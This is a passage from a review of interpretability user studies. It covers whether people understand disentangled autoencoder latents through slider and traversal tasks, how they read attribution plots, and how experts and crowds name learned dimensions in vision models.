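The agreement is good evidence of understanding because the users worked separately. However, each version had only five users, the researchers decided which names counted as consistent, and nobody tested whether a new person could use the names. Users also reported less understanding when there were more latents. When users of the model with digit labels were asked whether they understood many of the latents, their average answer was 3.6 out of 5 with five latents and 2.4 with ten.

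### Did users only search by trial and error?

A user can match a target without understanding the latents, by moving one slider until the agreement stops rising and then trying the next. If disentangled models just make this search easier, the results are weak evidence that users understand the latents. Ross and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the results, but give several reasons why it can't explain them all.

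The students said that with the plain autoencoder, they tended to watch the agreement figure and adjust sliders one at a time or at random. One said this took so little thought that you could hold a conversation while doing it. With the labelled model, they said they picked a slider they understood and knew roughly which way to move it. Users improved most consistently between the early and later questions when they had the true factors or the labelled model. With the plain autoencoder they sometimes got worse, perhaps because they gave up.

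Ross and colleagues also argue that a model that can produce fewer images should be easier to search, so they use reconstruction error as a rough guide to the range of images each model can produce. The labelled model reconstructed digits more accurately than the β-TCVAE (an error of 20.8 against 25.4), which implies a larger space to search, but people did better with the labelled model. On Sinelines, people did best with the true factors, which can produce every curve exactly.

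These arguments consider how large the search is, but not how the directions of the sliders affect it. Suppose that the mismatch between two pictures is $9a^2 + b^2$, where $a$ is the error in position and $b$ the error in size. With one slider for each factor, a user who sets each slider in turn to its best point reaches the target in a single pass. If the sliders are rotated by 45 degrees, each further pass leaves 64% of the remaining error in the slider settings, so it takes about five passes to cut that error to a tenth. A program with no understanding of the sliders would therefore also do better with the aligned ones.

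The names and the students' comments show that some users understood the latents, but the share of targets matched depends on both how well users understand the latents and how easy the search is. Researchers could separate the two by running a simple search program on the same targets with the same number of slider movements. If people outperform the program by more on disentangled models than on entangled ones, the extra advantage is probably due to understanding.

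### Reading a latent from pictures

Papers usually print pictures instead of offering sliders, so Ross and colleagues also tested a static task. People saw one image and had to decide whether a particular latent was low, medium or high. The page also showed either latent traversals (five rows of seven images) or sets of eight example images for each of the three levels. People answered two questions about each latent and were told after each answer whether it was right. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

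| Data set and pictures | Plain autoencoder | VAE | True factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, examples | 61% | 76% | 75% |
| dSprites, traversals | 56% | 73% | 60% |
| Sinelines, examples | 81% | 67% | 65% |

When shown example images from dSprites, people interpreted the true factors somewhat better than the plain autoencoder's latents. With traversals the gap was only four points, and on Sinelines people did better with the entangled model. No difference in the static task met the corrected significance threshold.

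The students commented that they could read a latent without understanding it, by comparing the image with the pictures on the page and choosing the closest match. On Sinelines, the plain autoencoder's "high" examples all looked alike, as did its "low" ones, which made matching easy. Some of the true factors were hard to read. A rotation just above zero looks the same as one just below a full turn, so people were close to guessing on rotation and on the phase of the sine wave. A change in the wave's frequency is nearly invisible when its amplitude is small.

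In the dSprites traversals, people answered almost every question about vertical position correctly but struggled with horizontal position. Ross and colleagues suggest that the layout caused this, because a shape moving sideways is hard to follow in a row of images that also runs sideways.

People's own sense of how well they understood the latents was no more reliable. When given examples on dSprites, they rated how much each latent "makes sense" at 3.9 out of 5 for the plain autoencoder, 4.0 for the VAE and 3.8 for the true factors.

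This matters for every paper whose main evidence is a printed traversal. Pastrana reports three latents of handwritten digits that control line weight, tilt and width. These names are plausible, and Ross and colleagues' users gave similar names to the latents of the labelled model, which, like Pastrana's, receives the digit's class separately. But a traversal that looks clear to its author is weak evidence, since people found the latents of an entangled model about as sensible as the true factors. Müller and colleagues' search for shortcuts depends on a human judge. They write that the pictures let the judge decide "easily", but they report no test of how well judges read them. In their COVID-19 X-rays, the patient's position and the appearance of the lungs changed together along one latent. A judge could correctly see the shortcut in that traversal and overlook the sign of disease.

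Reading off a latent's value is different from naming the latent, so the static task doesn't prove that traversals are useless. It does show that a paper needs a control. Researchers could mix their traversals with some from a plain autoencoder, or from the same VAE with its latents rotated, and ask people to name them without knowing which is which. If several people independently give the same names to the VAE's latents but not to the controls, the names mean something. Researchers could also publish the sliders, as Ross and colleagues did. Their models ran in ordinary web browsers, and only two of several hundred users reported problems.

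Sliders have limits too. Eight of the ten students said the agreement figure didn't match how similar the digits looked to them. People can't keep a hundred sliders in mind at once, and data such as sound or medical records would need a different display.

### Attribution with real users

People also struggle to understand and use feature attribution plots. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicts whether a person has a high income. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so its plots show exactly what it computes.

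The researchers had set up six common problems for the 11 participants to find. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four participants noticed the problem. One participant saw the jump, couldn't explain it, and decided that it "makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

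In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, those with SHAP read their plots less accurately than those with the GAM and found the work harder. The two groups saw different models, though these were about equally accurate. Some participants got plots with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This lowered their confidence in the model but not in the explanation, and few people in any group voiced suspicion. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards calling the model ready for use. Participants had experience of machine learning, a tutorial, and inputs with familiar names such as age and education, so SHAP scores for unnamed latents would be even harder to understand.

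Even a correct explanation may not help people understand a model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial time series, where common knowledge couldn't help them. The explanations, in the style of feature attributions, were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Fewer people predicted accurately when the explanations were less correct, but even with fully correct ones, only some participants did much better than chance. People's ratings of their own understanding correlated with their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

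Some participants in that study predicted the AI's decisions well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. This suggests that researchers have to test separately whether people can state a latent's meaning and whether they can use the latent. The slider task measures use, and only participants in the small think-aloud study were asked to name the latents.

Other user studies measure outcomes that are less direct evidence of understanding. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested explanations of predictions about business processes. Feature-importance scores made people agree slightly less with an inaccurate model, as they should, but the result (p = 0.043) is weak evidence when a study runs many tests. No type of explanation detectably affected people's confidence in their decisions. Counterfactual explanations, which show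 how the input would have to change to alter the prediction, improved task performance but left users less satisfied, so satisfaction is a poor substitute for a test of performance. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave 20 people a tool that includes Kernel SHAP and aimed to measure usability and satisfaction.

### Experts and crowds

Recent studies in which experts or crowds interpret learned dimensions have mostly used models other than disentangled VAEs. The best-known medical example is DISCOVER. In *Visual interpretability of image-based classification models by generative latent space disentanglement* (2024), Rotem, Schwartz and colleagues applied it to a classifier that rates the quality of embryos for in vitro fertilisation. DISCOVER generates versions of an embryo image in which one latent is exaggerated, and an expert decides what has changed.

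The model is an adversarial autoencoder rather than a VAE, so it uses a competing network instead of a divergence term to push the latents towards a chosen distribution. Further penalties reduce the correlations between latents and tie some of them to the classifier's output. The latents are therefore meant to explain one classifier, not to recover all the factors in the images.

Rotem and colleagues report that they confirmed the latents for known embryo properties quantitatively, which is stronger evidence than naming them by eye. They also report finding properties that nobody had explicitly measured before. Americans for BGU, a group that supports the researchers' university, quotes the embryologist Daniela Gilboa as saying that one such property, the density of the blastocyst (an embryo about five days old), is important but very hard to judge by eye. Gilboa is an expert, but she is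 also a co-author and the chief executive of a fertility company, AIVF. Having outside embryologists name the latents without knowing the researchers' names for them would be a stronger test. DISCOVER also produced no latent for the inner cell mass, the part of the embryo that becomes the fetus, although the quality labels used to train the classifier were based partly on it.

Rotem and Zaritsky (2024), in *DISentangled Counterfactual Visual interpretER (DISCOVER) generalizes to natural images*, used the same method on classifiers that tell dogs from cats and men from women. They looked at altered pictures to name the three latents most correlated with each classifier's score. The names were nose size, muzzle area and face size for dogs and cats, and "cheeks and jawline", "eyebrows and hair", and eyes for men and women. The names for human faces agree with earlier research on how men's and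 women's faces differ, but two of them join separate features with "and", which may mean that those latents are still mixed. The paper reports no test with users.

Generative networks without an encoder have many more dimensions for people to name. *Concept-based reasoning in medical imaging* uses 512 directions from StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on pictures of the gut, as candidate medical concepts. A person has to sort them because some, such as inflammation, matter for diagnosis, while others only reflect anatomy or blur.

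*Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to the rotation problem. Its method, CEDAR, takes the numbers a vision-language model computes for an image and rotates them so that a few coordinates carry most of the information. Software then gives each coordinate the closest word from a fixed vocabulary. In two user studies, people preferred these words to those from a sparse autoencoder (a network that spreads the same information over many more dimensions) and more often picked them as relevant to the image. This supports the idea that a good rotation can make existing information easier to name. But the participants judged whether words fit a picture, and a word can fit without describing everything its coordinate responds to.

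The largest set of human judgements comes from Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They measured how similarly each of 162 vision models represents every pair in a set of 22,248 images, then used matrix factorisation to break these similarities down into 50 dimensions per model. They scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. For 1,059 of the dimensions, crowd workers looked at the 64 images with the highest values and said whether the images shared a concept, an appearance, both or neither.

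The workers found no common concept or appearance in 78% of the dimensions least shared between models, compared with 4% of the most widely shared. A single worker agreed with the majority about two-thirds of the time, so individual ratings are noisy, but noise alone can't explain a difference this large. The workers only chose a category, so the study doesn't show that they could name a dimension precisely or predict its value for a new image.

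If the same holds for VAEs, latents that reappear across training runs should be easier for people to interpret, which researchers could check with the slider task. Mahner and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.01) between how widely shared a dimension is and how much it contributes to its model's similarities. The dimensions that people couldn't interpret were therefore not minor, and an account that covers only clearly named dimensions could omit much of what a model represents.
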